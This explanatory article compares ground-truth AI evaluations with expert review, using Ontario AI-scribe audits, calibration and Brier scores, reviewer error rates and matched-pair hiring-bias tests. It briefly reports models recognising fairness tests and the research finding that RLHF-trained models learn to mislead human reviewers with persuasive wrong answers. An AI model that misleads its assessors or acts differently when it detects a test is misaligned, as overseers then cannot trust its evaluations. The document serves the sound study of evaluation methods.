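# Testing AI systems against ground truth and judging them by expert review: what each finds and what each misses

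## The two ways of assessing an AI system

People who build, buy or regulate an AI system need to know how often it gets things wrong, and there are two broad ways to find out. In a ground-truth evaluation, evaluators compare the system's output with answers they already have. Ground truth is the correct answer or the actual outcome for a case, established independently of the system under assessment. An evaluation's answer key is the set of labels, tests or recorded outcomes that stand for ground truth. In a qualitative review, people who know the subject read the system's output, or use the system in their work, and judge how good it is without an answer key.

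### AI scribes in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario has assessed AI scribes in both ways. These programs record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and write a medical note from it.

The qualitative review came from a 2024 pilot. *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (Centre for Digital Health Evaluation, 2024) surveyed 152 family doctors and nurse practitioners who had used one of three AI scribes across 17,415 patient visits. Of these clinicians, 65.8% found the notes accurate, 49.3% agreed that any errors were minor, and 82.3% wanted to keep using a scribe. They reported spending three fewer hours a week on administrative work. One family doctor, late in a long career, called the scribe a "game changer" and now planned to practise for at least another ten years.

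Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the ground-truth evaluation as part of a procurement. It gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved vendors and reported in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that all 20 had produced inaccurate notes. Nine had added things nobody said, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses". Twelve had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen had left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

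These results are less contradictory than they look, because the auditors counted vendors that made an error at least once, whereas the survey counted doctors who held an opinion. The auditors' test also used only two recordings, so if one contained a drug name that is hard to make out, a dozen scribes could have failed on the same word. The published figures do not show whether the three scribes in the pilot are among the 20. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, physicians objected that doctors are expected to check the notes, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. The doctors in the pilot said they always reviewed and edited a note before saving it, so the survey measured something closer to the scribe plus a doctor, while the procurement test measured the scribe alone.

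But nobody measured how well the doctors checked the notes. Doctors can only report the errors they noticed, so a survey misses the rest. The evaluators with the recordings could count wrong drugs because they knew which drug was right.

Supply Ontario made little use of that knowledge. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the vendors' scores, or 4%, against 30% for having a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for it and still win approval.

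People compared the notes with the recordings, but this was still a ground-truth evaluation because they had something to check the notes against. Conversely, an assessment can produce thousands of numbers and still be a qualitative review if those numbers are ratings that people gave without an answer key.

### Where ground truth comes from

Evaluators get their answer keys from four kinds of source, and the sources deserve different amounts of trust.

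An evaluator can test a system **by construction**, which means making the case and therefore knowing the answer. Whoever staged the simulated visits in Ontario decided which drug the doctor would name, so the name of the drug is not a matter of opinion. The results are strong evidence about whatever the evaluator put into the case, but weaker evidence about real cases, which may be easier or harder. They also depend on how the test is run. Ontario's vendors produced their notes offline and sent them in, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Evaluators also make mistakes when they write the answers. *EngTrace* (2025) is a set of engineering problems built from templates, each with a computed answer. In one template, the question calls for several results, but the answer line contains only the last.

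**In a mechanical check**, a program decides whether the output is right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of techniques that make language models cheaper or faster to run, uses typical checks for mathematics and programming. For mathematics, the model must end with a line giving its final answer, and a script compares that number with a computed one, within a tolerance. For programming, the script takes the longest block of code from the response, removes any tests the model wrote for itself, and runs the code against hidden tests with a time limit. The equivalent for mathematical proofs is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

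This is the most reliable of the four sources, but it shows only whether an answer passes the hidden tests, and the user may have needed something those tests do not cover. A verdict also describes a single run. With the usual randomness in its output, the unmodified model in that study got the same result in two runs on only 31 of 40 harder problems.

**By later outcome.** The system makes a forecast, and the evaluator waits to see what happens. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is a great advantage, but waiting takes time and the record is often incomplete. A parole board, for example, learns how the prisoners it released behaved, but not how those it kept in would have behaved. Worse, a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on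 a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions look accurate.

**By expert consensus.** When there is no recording, program or outcome to check against, evaluators ask several experts and treat the answer they agree on as the truth. This is the weakest source of ground truth, and many answer keys are written records of expert opinion. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of the quality of AI news reporting, had experts judge whether individual claims were true. Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A fact-checker then rechecked more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and a model judge (a language model used as a grader) had marked false. In 60% of them, the model judge was right or the claim was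 open to real doubt. For example, one article said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Taking more care does not always make experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors, for a total of 8,640 ratings. They disagreed even though they had first trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes. Interviews afterwards suggested that they had understood the instructions but were working from different professional frameworks. If that is right, averaging their scores produces a number that matches no psychiatrist's view of good care.

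### Forms of qualitative review

The most familiar form of expert review is hands-on testing, in which reviewers use the system themselves, either for their normal work or in a deliberate attempt to make it fail. The doctors in the Ontario pilot used the scribes for their normal work, and their comments went well beyond accuracy. They reported that the scribes had trouble telling several speakers apart, handled conversations in more than one language badly, and missed a physical examination unless the doctor described it aloud. Supply Ontario's test did cover multiple speakers, under a different heading, but a test with two recordings can find only the problems its designers thought to include.

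Reviewers can also read transcripts to see how the system arrived at a result, which a score does not show. A transcript may be a conversation between the system and a user or, for an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, a log of the commands it ran and the text it generated.

Reviewers can also grade a system's output without an answer key, using a scale or a written standard. In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes scored consistently lower, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Including human notes was an improvement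 on the Ontario test, which had no such comparison and so could not show whether doctors make the same mistakes. But a scale that mixes accuracy with organisation does not show how many drugs were recorded wrongly.

Research mathematics depends on grading by experts when a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose that no proof checker can check. First Proof is a challenge in which AI systems attempt research-level problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems from the first round, noting in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that OpenAI had been confident of one proof that experts later judged incorrect. For the next round, mathematicians spent two days at Harvard refereeing the answers. They passed a proof as basically correct if its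 flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

### The system's errors and the assessor's errors

Every assessment involves two error rates: how often the system is wrong and how often the assessor misjudges it. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

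| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | 76 (correct acceptance) | 4 (false alarm) | 80 |
| **Output is wrong** | 10 (missed error) | 10 (caught error) | 20 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The system's error rate is 20%. The reviewer accepted 10 of the 20 wrong outputs, so the reviewer's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as right, is 50%. Without an answer key, the reviewer sees only the bottom row of the table and, having rejected 14 outputs, will report an error rate of 14%.

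The trouble is that many different tables have the same bottom line. Take a better system, with 10 wrong outputs in 100, and a fussier reviewer who accepts 5 of those 10 and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones. This reviewer also accepts 86 outputs and rejects 14. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *f* the reviewer's false positive rate and *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, then the share of outputs accepted is

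*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *e f*

The reviewer knows *A*, but finding *e* also requires measuring *f* and *r* on cases with known answers. If the reviewer accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones, so that *f* equals 1 − *r*, then *A* is the same however many errors the system makes, and the review gives no information about them.

An assessor's accuracy can be measured with just a set of outputs that have been both judged and checked. The study of techniques for speeding up models measured its model judge this way. On the harder problems, the judge gave an average rating of 6.07 to answers that passed the mechanical check and 2.45 to those that failed, and it rated all nine arithmetic errors below 6. The judge came close to matching the check, but the tasks were sums and short programs, where a grader can often redo the work.

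Researchers can test automatic checks in the same way as other assessors. For *EngTrace*, pairs of engineers read 144 of the automatic verdicts on final answers and agreed with each other on 97% of them. In six of their readings, an engineer called an answer wrong that the check had passed, each time because of the last digit of a number. This error rate is known, and it is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

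### The older argument for counting

Psychologists were arguing about professional judgement long before there were AI systems to assess. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether a professional who thinks over a file of facts about a person makes better predictions than a clerk who puts the same facts into a formula.

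One of the studies Meehl reviewed concerned parole from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. According to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, predictions of success based on the count were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. For predictions of failure, the count was right 69% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists had also been free to leave out doubtful cases. Across 16 to 20 such studies, depending on which ones qualify, Meehl found only one in which the professionals clearly did better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he thought a sweeping generalisation premature.

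Later evidence supported the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which William Grove and four colleagues published in full as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They counted one side as better in a study if the gap was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. In the published version, formulas did better in 63 studies, professionals did better in 8, and 65 were roughly ties, even though the professionals had more information in most of the studies. Experience made little difference, and professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had access to an interview with the person.

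Inconsistency explains much of why experts predict less accurately than formulas. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the equations were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because an equation, unlike a person, weighs the same facts the same way every time. Meehl had noticed something similar in a study where skilled readers of interview notes rated specific features of each case. A crude formula could predict the outcome from their ratings, but the readers' own predictions had no predictive value.

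Expert intuition can still be reliable. Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting its failures, and Klein, who had spent his documenting its successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters lack reliable cues. A person can also be expert at one task and not at another. Auditors, for example, are good with accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

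An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but the feeling persisted.

By this standard, many people who review AI output are poorly placed to become good at it. A doctor who overlooks a missing detail in an AI scribe's note may never find out, or may hear of the consequences months later with no way to trace them to the note.

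Meehl's result does not transfer directly to the assessment of AI, though. He compared a formula with professional judgement as ways of predicting what people would do, and scored both against what those people then did. A ground-truth evaluation corresponds to that scoring, not to the formula, so the formula's success does not prove that a test score is a better assessment than an expert's careful reading. It does show that professional judgement also needs to be scored against outcomes.

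The tasks also differ. Meehl's clinicians had to combine many weak cues into one forecast, which people do badly. Noticing that a note names the wrong drug means spotting one specific thing, which is closer to what the skilled readers in his example did well. Grove and Meehl also limited their claim to decisions about individual cases and accepted that clinical experience is a source of new ideas. Reading transcripts to find out what might be wrong with a system is exploratory work of that kind. Finally, a formula needs a reliable, measurable outcome to predict, a stock of similar cases, and stable conditions. Parole boards had all of these, but an evaluator of a chatbot's mental-health advice has three psychiatrists who disagree about what good advice is, and a model that its developer may replace before the ratings are finished.

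## How a test against known answers is built and scored

In VentureBeat's *An eval harness found what qualitative review couldn't* (August 2026), a developer describes testing an AI tool that diagnoses faults in data migration. When a company copies records from one database to another, the two can stop matching, for example because someone renamed a column or the code that converts the values has a bug. The tool uses a language model to produce a ranked list of likely causes. According to the article, early versions gave fluent explanations that were often wrong. The developer argues that many teams release such tools after checking only that the output sounds right.

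The developer instead wrote an evaluation harness, a program that runs a system through a set of test cases and scores the results. The test cases were invented migrations in which the developer knew the cause of each fault, and the score depended on whether the tool listed that cause and how high it ranked it. The tool handled changes to a database's structure reliably but often named the wrong cause when the fault was in the conversion code. It was confidently wrong most often when different faults had overlapping signs.

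This is one practitioner's report on one tool. The developer's claim that reading the output would never have revealed the pattern is an opinion, and an engineer who knew the databases well might have caught some of the errors. But reading a few explanations would not have produced an error rate for each kind of fault.

### Building the cases

To build a test case for a tool that diagnoses faults in data migrations, a developer takes a working migration, breaks it in one known way, and saves the resulting logs and mismatched records as the tool's input. The developer also records the fault as the correct answer. A case with one fault and no unrelated errors is easy to build but usually too easy to solve. In real migrations, unrelated errors clutter the logs, and a missing value can come from a renamed column or a failed conversion. A test without these complications would make the tool look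 much better than it is.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured how much the distractions matter. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, wrote a collection of financial and insurance documents, so the source of every fact was known. Six models answered 41 questions about them, once with only the relevant documents and once with the whole collection. Accuracy fell for every model, from a range of 83% to 89% with the relevant documents to a range of 68% to 81% with the whole collection. Each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much.

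The questions also varied in how many linked look-ups, or steps, they required. To find out whether a fund may buy more of a share, for example, an analyst must find the rules in force on the day, the relevant clause, and the fund's current value. These may be in three documents that don't refer to each other. When given only the relevant documents, all six models got every two-step question right. On five-step questions with the whole collection, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. This range is rough because there were only seven of those questions, each asked three times.

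A wrong answer in this test does not show why the model failed. The model may have missed the right document, misread it, or combined the facts badly. The tester's limits also affect the score. Claude Fable 5 gave 55% of its answers in the larger collection only after using up its search budget, so its result partly reflects the size of that budget.

Builders must also keep the answers away from the models. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model score well by recall. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand for *ConfidenceBench* and kept them private. Some ask for simple physical reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

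### Fixing the answers and the rules before the run

The tester should write down the correct answers before seeing any output. Someone who decides on the correct answer after reading a persuasive explanation is judging whether the explanation persuades, which is a qualitative review even if it produces a score.

The same goes for the scoring rules. A tester who decides afterwards what counts as a correct answer, how to treat refusals, or which comparison matters most may improve the result without meaning to. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, dropped replies they couldn't parse and kept only the questions that every model had answered,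 which cut their set of logic questions from a law-school admission test from 230 to 86. Both rules are defensible, but they could give the same model quite different scores.

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning that they filed their analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan had no rule for hedged replies from the models, such as "maybe", which occurred 54 times. The researchers excluded these replies and reported that they had. Preregistration lets readers see which decisions were made after the plan was filed.

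Testers also sometimes find faults in the questions only after a run, and can then report the score with and without the correction. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and state its chance of solving each one before trying. An audit later found that eight of the problems already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and that five had defective wording. In two of those five, the model had given a correct answer that relied on a condition being missing from the question. The success rate was 13 out of 100 before these corrections and 9 out of 87 after.

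### Scoring a ranked list

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. This is too crude for a tool that returns a ranked list of possible causes, since a list with the true cause in second place is still of some help to an engineer. A common alternative is the **reciprocal rank**, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, or 0 if the answer is not on the list. If the true cause ranks first, second and fourth in three cases and is missing from the list in another, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.44.

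This average can hide important differences between tools. A tool that puts the true cause second every time scores 0.5, and so does a tool that puts it first in half the cases and omits it in the other half. An engineer who checks every suggestion would much prefer the first tool because it always lists the true cause, but a company that automatically applies the top suggestion would get only wrong repairs from it. The tester should therefore choose a score that matches how people will use the output, and probably also report the share of cases in which the correct answer ranks first.

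### Scoring confidence

If a tool also gives a confidence level with each answer, a tester can measure its calibration, which is how closely those confidence levels match the share of answers that are correct. In a hypothetical test of a migration tool, there are 200 cases, 50 for each of four types of fault, and the tool gives 90% confidence for every answer.

| Type of fault (invented data) | Correct | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Brier score |
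|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed columns | 48 of 50 | 96% | −6 points | 0.042 |
| Missing records | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 points | 0.090 |
| Conversion bugs | 30 of 50 | 60% | +30 points | 0.330 |
| Overlapping signs | 17 of 50 | 34% | +56 points | 0.538 |
| **All cases** | 140 of 200 | 70% | +20 points | 0.250 |

The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy. Write *pᵢ* for the confidence stated in case *i*, as a number from 0 to 1, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over *n* cases, the gap is

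*G* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)

A positive gap means overconfidence. The gap is 20 points overall (0.90 − 0.70) but 56 points for faults with overlapping signs (0.90 − 0.34).

The Brier score squares each difference before averaging:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a tool's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is zero. If a tool gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 70% of them right, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so its score is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.25. A tool that gave 50% confidence for every answer would get the same score.

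Squaring the errors rewards honesty. If the tool can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is state its true accuracy of 70% for every diagnosis, which lowers the score to 0.21. If it could recognise the type of fault and state 96%, 90%, 60% or 34% accordingly, the score would fall to about 0.15 with no more correct answers, and engineers would know which diagnoses to check.

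Because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, many studies also report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester sorts answers into bands of stated confidence, such as 80–90%, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each. The result depends on where the tester draws the bands. In the invented test, every answer falls into the same band and the error is 0.20, but the tester can trace it to the overlapping signs only by sorting the cases by type.

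### Breaking the score down by type of case

The 70% in the invented test is an average over a mix of faults the tester chose. If, in practice, seven faults in ten were changed columns and each of the other types made up one in ten, the tool would be right about 86% of the time. If seven in ten had overlapping signs instead, it would be right about 48% of the time. An overall score is therefore little guide to a system's accuracy in use unless the tester knows roughly how common each type of case is in practice.

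Small groups give imprecise results. With 17 right out of 50, a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 22% to 48%. That is precise enough to show that the tool handles overlapping signs worse than conversion bugs, but the difference between 48 and 45 could easily be due to chance. The tester should also choose the types before the run, because repeatedly sorting the same 200 results in new ways will eventually produce a group that looks terrible by luck.

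Grouping close variants of the same question can also help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts, in families of four, that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and variants. Part of that fall is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, the lower figure may be more useful to someone who depends on the system every day. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

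### How many cases are enough

Suppose a reviewer reads 20 random outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the system's true error rate is *e*, the chance that 20 random outputs contain no errors is (1 − *e*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is 13.9%. So at 95% confidence, the sample rules out only error rates above about 14%. To rule out rates above 1%, the reviewer would need 299 outputs without an error.

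Even that assumes that the reviewer notices every error and that the sample is random. A reviewer who accepts half of all wrong outputs could see the same clean sample from a system with an error rate of 28%. People who try out a tool also tend to start with ordinary cases, not a random sample. In the invented test, a tool that fails on two thirds of faults with overlapping signs would still get 20 out of 20 cases of changed columns right 44% of the time.

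Comparing two good systems takes far more cases. Imagine that one model is right 90% of the time and another 92%. On a test of 200 cases, the expected difference is four answers, which is well within the range of chance. In general, if each model answers *n* separate cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / *n*]

A standard test with a 5% significance threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 0.02, this requires about 3,200 cases per model.

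A tester comparing two models needs fewer cases if both models get the same ones, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the better model alone is right in 4% of cases and the weaker model alone in 2%, about 1,200 shared cases are enough.

The cases must also be independent. Asking the same question three times shows how much a model's answers vary, but the three answers are not independent cases, because a model that misunderstands the question may well get all three wrong. Sánchez planned 123 answers per model in each condition, three for each of 41 questions.

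Many testers never calculate the uncertainty in a score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 evaluation harnesses and found that only 22.8% do this calculation, and only 8.8% warn the user when a score has dropped since the last run. Harnesses also have bugs. In ordinary software, a bug often makes a test fail outright, but in a harness it may only move an average by a point or two, and a tester who doesn't know how much the score varies by chance is unlikely to notice.

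### How well calibrated current models are

The full headline of the VentureBeat article says that AI models are "most confident when wrong". The developer found only that the tool's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Larger studies from 2026 mostly find that stated confidence carries some information about accuracy but falls too little as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Their confidence was too high on the logic questions and too low on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

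Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test that varies only difficulty. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the answer key doesn't depend on when a particular person died. On average, the models stated 34.2% confidence that their guesses were within one year, while the true probability was 9.6%. They stated 80.5% confidence that their guesses were within 20 years, and the true probability was 92.0%.

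Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on this test than other models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.94 against 0.48).

The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues vary even more. Across 15 models, the best Brier score was 0.103, by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the worst was 0.367, by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer was right less often than the two best models (70.5% of the time, against 76.0% and 82.7%)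 but was better at judging which answers were likely to be right.

One group of 50 questions asked for things that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models gave about 25% confidence, a reasonable level, but their answers were correct far more often than that. Perhaps the true answers were more plausible than the wrong options, in which case the questions partly explain the apparent underconfidence.

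Models do much worse on questions that are far too hard for them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), language models got 16% to 29% of ten-option exam questions right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

Even a strong model can be badly overconfident if the problems are hard enough. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chance of solving each of 87 valid open problems. The forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%) in under three weeks, with proofs or counterexamples that a proof checker verified. That is impressive, but the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

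The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. These rates are uncertain because there were only nine successes. The design also makes overconfidence more likely, because the model picked problems it rated at 50% or better, and selecting this way favours problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

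Sánchez, however, reports that models searching the document collection stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, much as the developer of the migration tool found. This may be because a model can't allow for a document it never found. A model may be well calibrated on exam questions but not on a search through company files, so a tester has to measure calibration on the task at hand.

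### Bias that shows only in matched pairs

A test against a known answer can be possible even when nobody knows the right answer in an individual case. There may be no correct decision on whether to interview a particular applicant, but an unbiased screener should treat two applications alike if they are identical except for the name. Any consistent difference in treatment must come from the names.

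Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of job applications for 6,006 real US job advertisements. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model read one application at a time and answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview.

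The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A reviewer looking at a single decision would miss this, because they would see whether the applicant got an interview but not whether another name would have changed the result.

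To find out whether a gap like this could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that got the same answer. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the name makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 186. The four pairs from each advertisement are not fully independent, so the researchers also recalculated the uncertainty by treating each advertisement as one unit, and they reached the same conclusion.

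Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those gaps were no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and think changes in training may explain it. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the study, so there is little evidence about that generation.

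The design of such a test can affect the result as much as the names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models rated applicants, decided yes or no, or ranked four applicants together. With 36 planned comparisons between groups, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance if no bias existed, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant.

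When a test finds no bias, the result is informative only if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the rankings for emergency medicine and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the uncertainty range for the smaller one included zero. The test would therefore have caught a large bias but could have missed a small one. In hiring, the researchers collected enough extra data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but they could not do so in lending or medicine.

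The researchers also found that the models recognised the usual kind of test. When four applications were identical apart from the names, every model ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a test that always ends in a tie gives no information, so the researchers had to disguise it by mixing applications of different quality. In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 of a position, an effect at least as large as any effect of race they measured.

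A name is also only one sign of a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a study of medical advice, cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signs of the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. A model that passes a test with names could still respond differently to dialect.

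In a side test with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran nearly mistook a difference between applications for an effect of race, an error that matched pairs are meant to prevent. The Black and White applicants had been given different applications, and Black applicants' ratings appeared to drop by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

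## Why wrong answers get past expert readers

A reviewer without an answer key has to judge an AI system's answer from the text and from whatever they have time to check. Proper checking is slow. A doctor verifying a suggested diagnosis must go back through the patient's record and consider the alternatives, which can take as long as making the diagnosis unaided. Reviewers who lack the time or knowledge for this judge the answer by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering.

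Judging an answer by how well it is written works fairly well when a person wrote it, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to write several clear, detailed pages about it. But language models can write a fluent, confident explanation of a wrong answer.

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the quality of a language model's writing matches the accuracy of its answers. Clinicians removed the most useful clues, in steps, from 40 rare medical cases. Language models then diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning, and physicians scored the results from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. As the clues were removed, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. On the versions with the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision was 0.453, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication.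 The correlation between the two qualities was 0.48, so a well-written answer was somewhat more likely to be right, but a reader who judged answers by their writing would often be mistaken.

### What an approval rate means

Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a system gets 40% of its answers right. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer approves 38 of the 40 correct ones and 36 of the 60 wrong ones. The approval rate is 74%, but nearly half of the approved answers are wrong.

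The same reviewer would give these results for better and worse systems:

| Answers that are correct | Answers the reviewer approves | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 72% |
| 40% | 74% | 49% |
| 60% | 81% | 30% |
| 80% | 88% | 14% |

For this reviewer, the earlier formula for the share of outputs accepted becomes *A* = 0.60 + 0.35*c*, where *c* is the share of correct answers. A system that is never right still gets 60% approval, and each ten-point gain in accuracy adds only 3.5 points. In a review of 100 answers, the approval rate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so chance could easily hide a ten-point gain in accuracy.

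The reviewer could also see an improvement that isn't there. If a developer makes the system's wrong answers more persuasive, so that the reviewer accepts 75% of them instead of 60%, approval rises from 74% to 83%, although accuracy is still 40%. If the reviewer still accepted only 60% of wrong answers, accuracy would have to rise to about 66% to reach the same approval rate. The approval rate alone can't show whether the system has become more accurate or its wrong answers more persuasive.

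### How often experts miss errors

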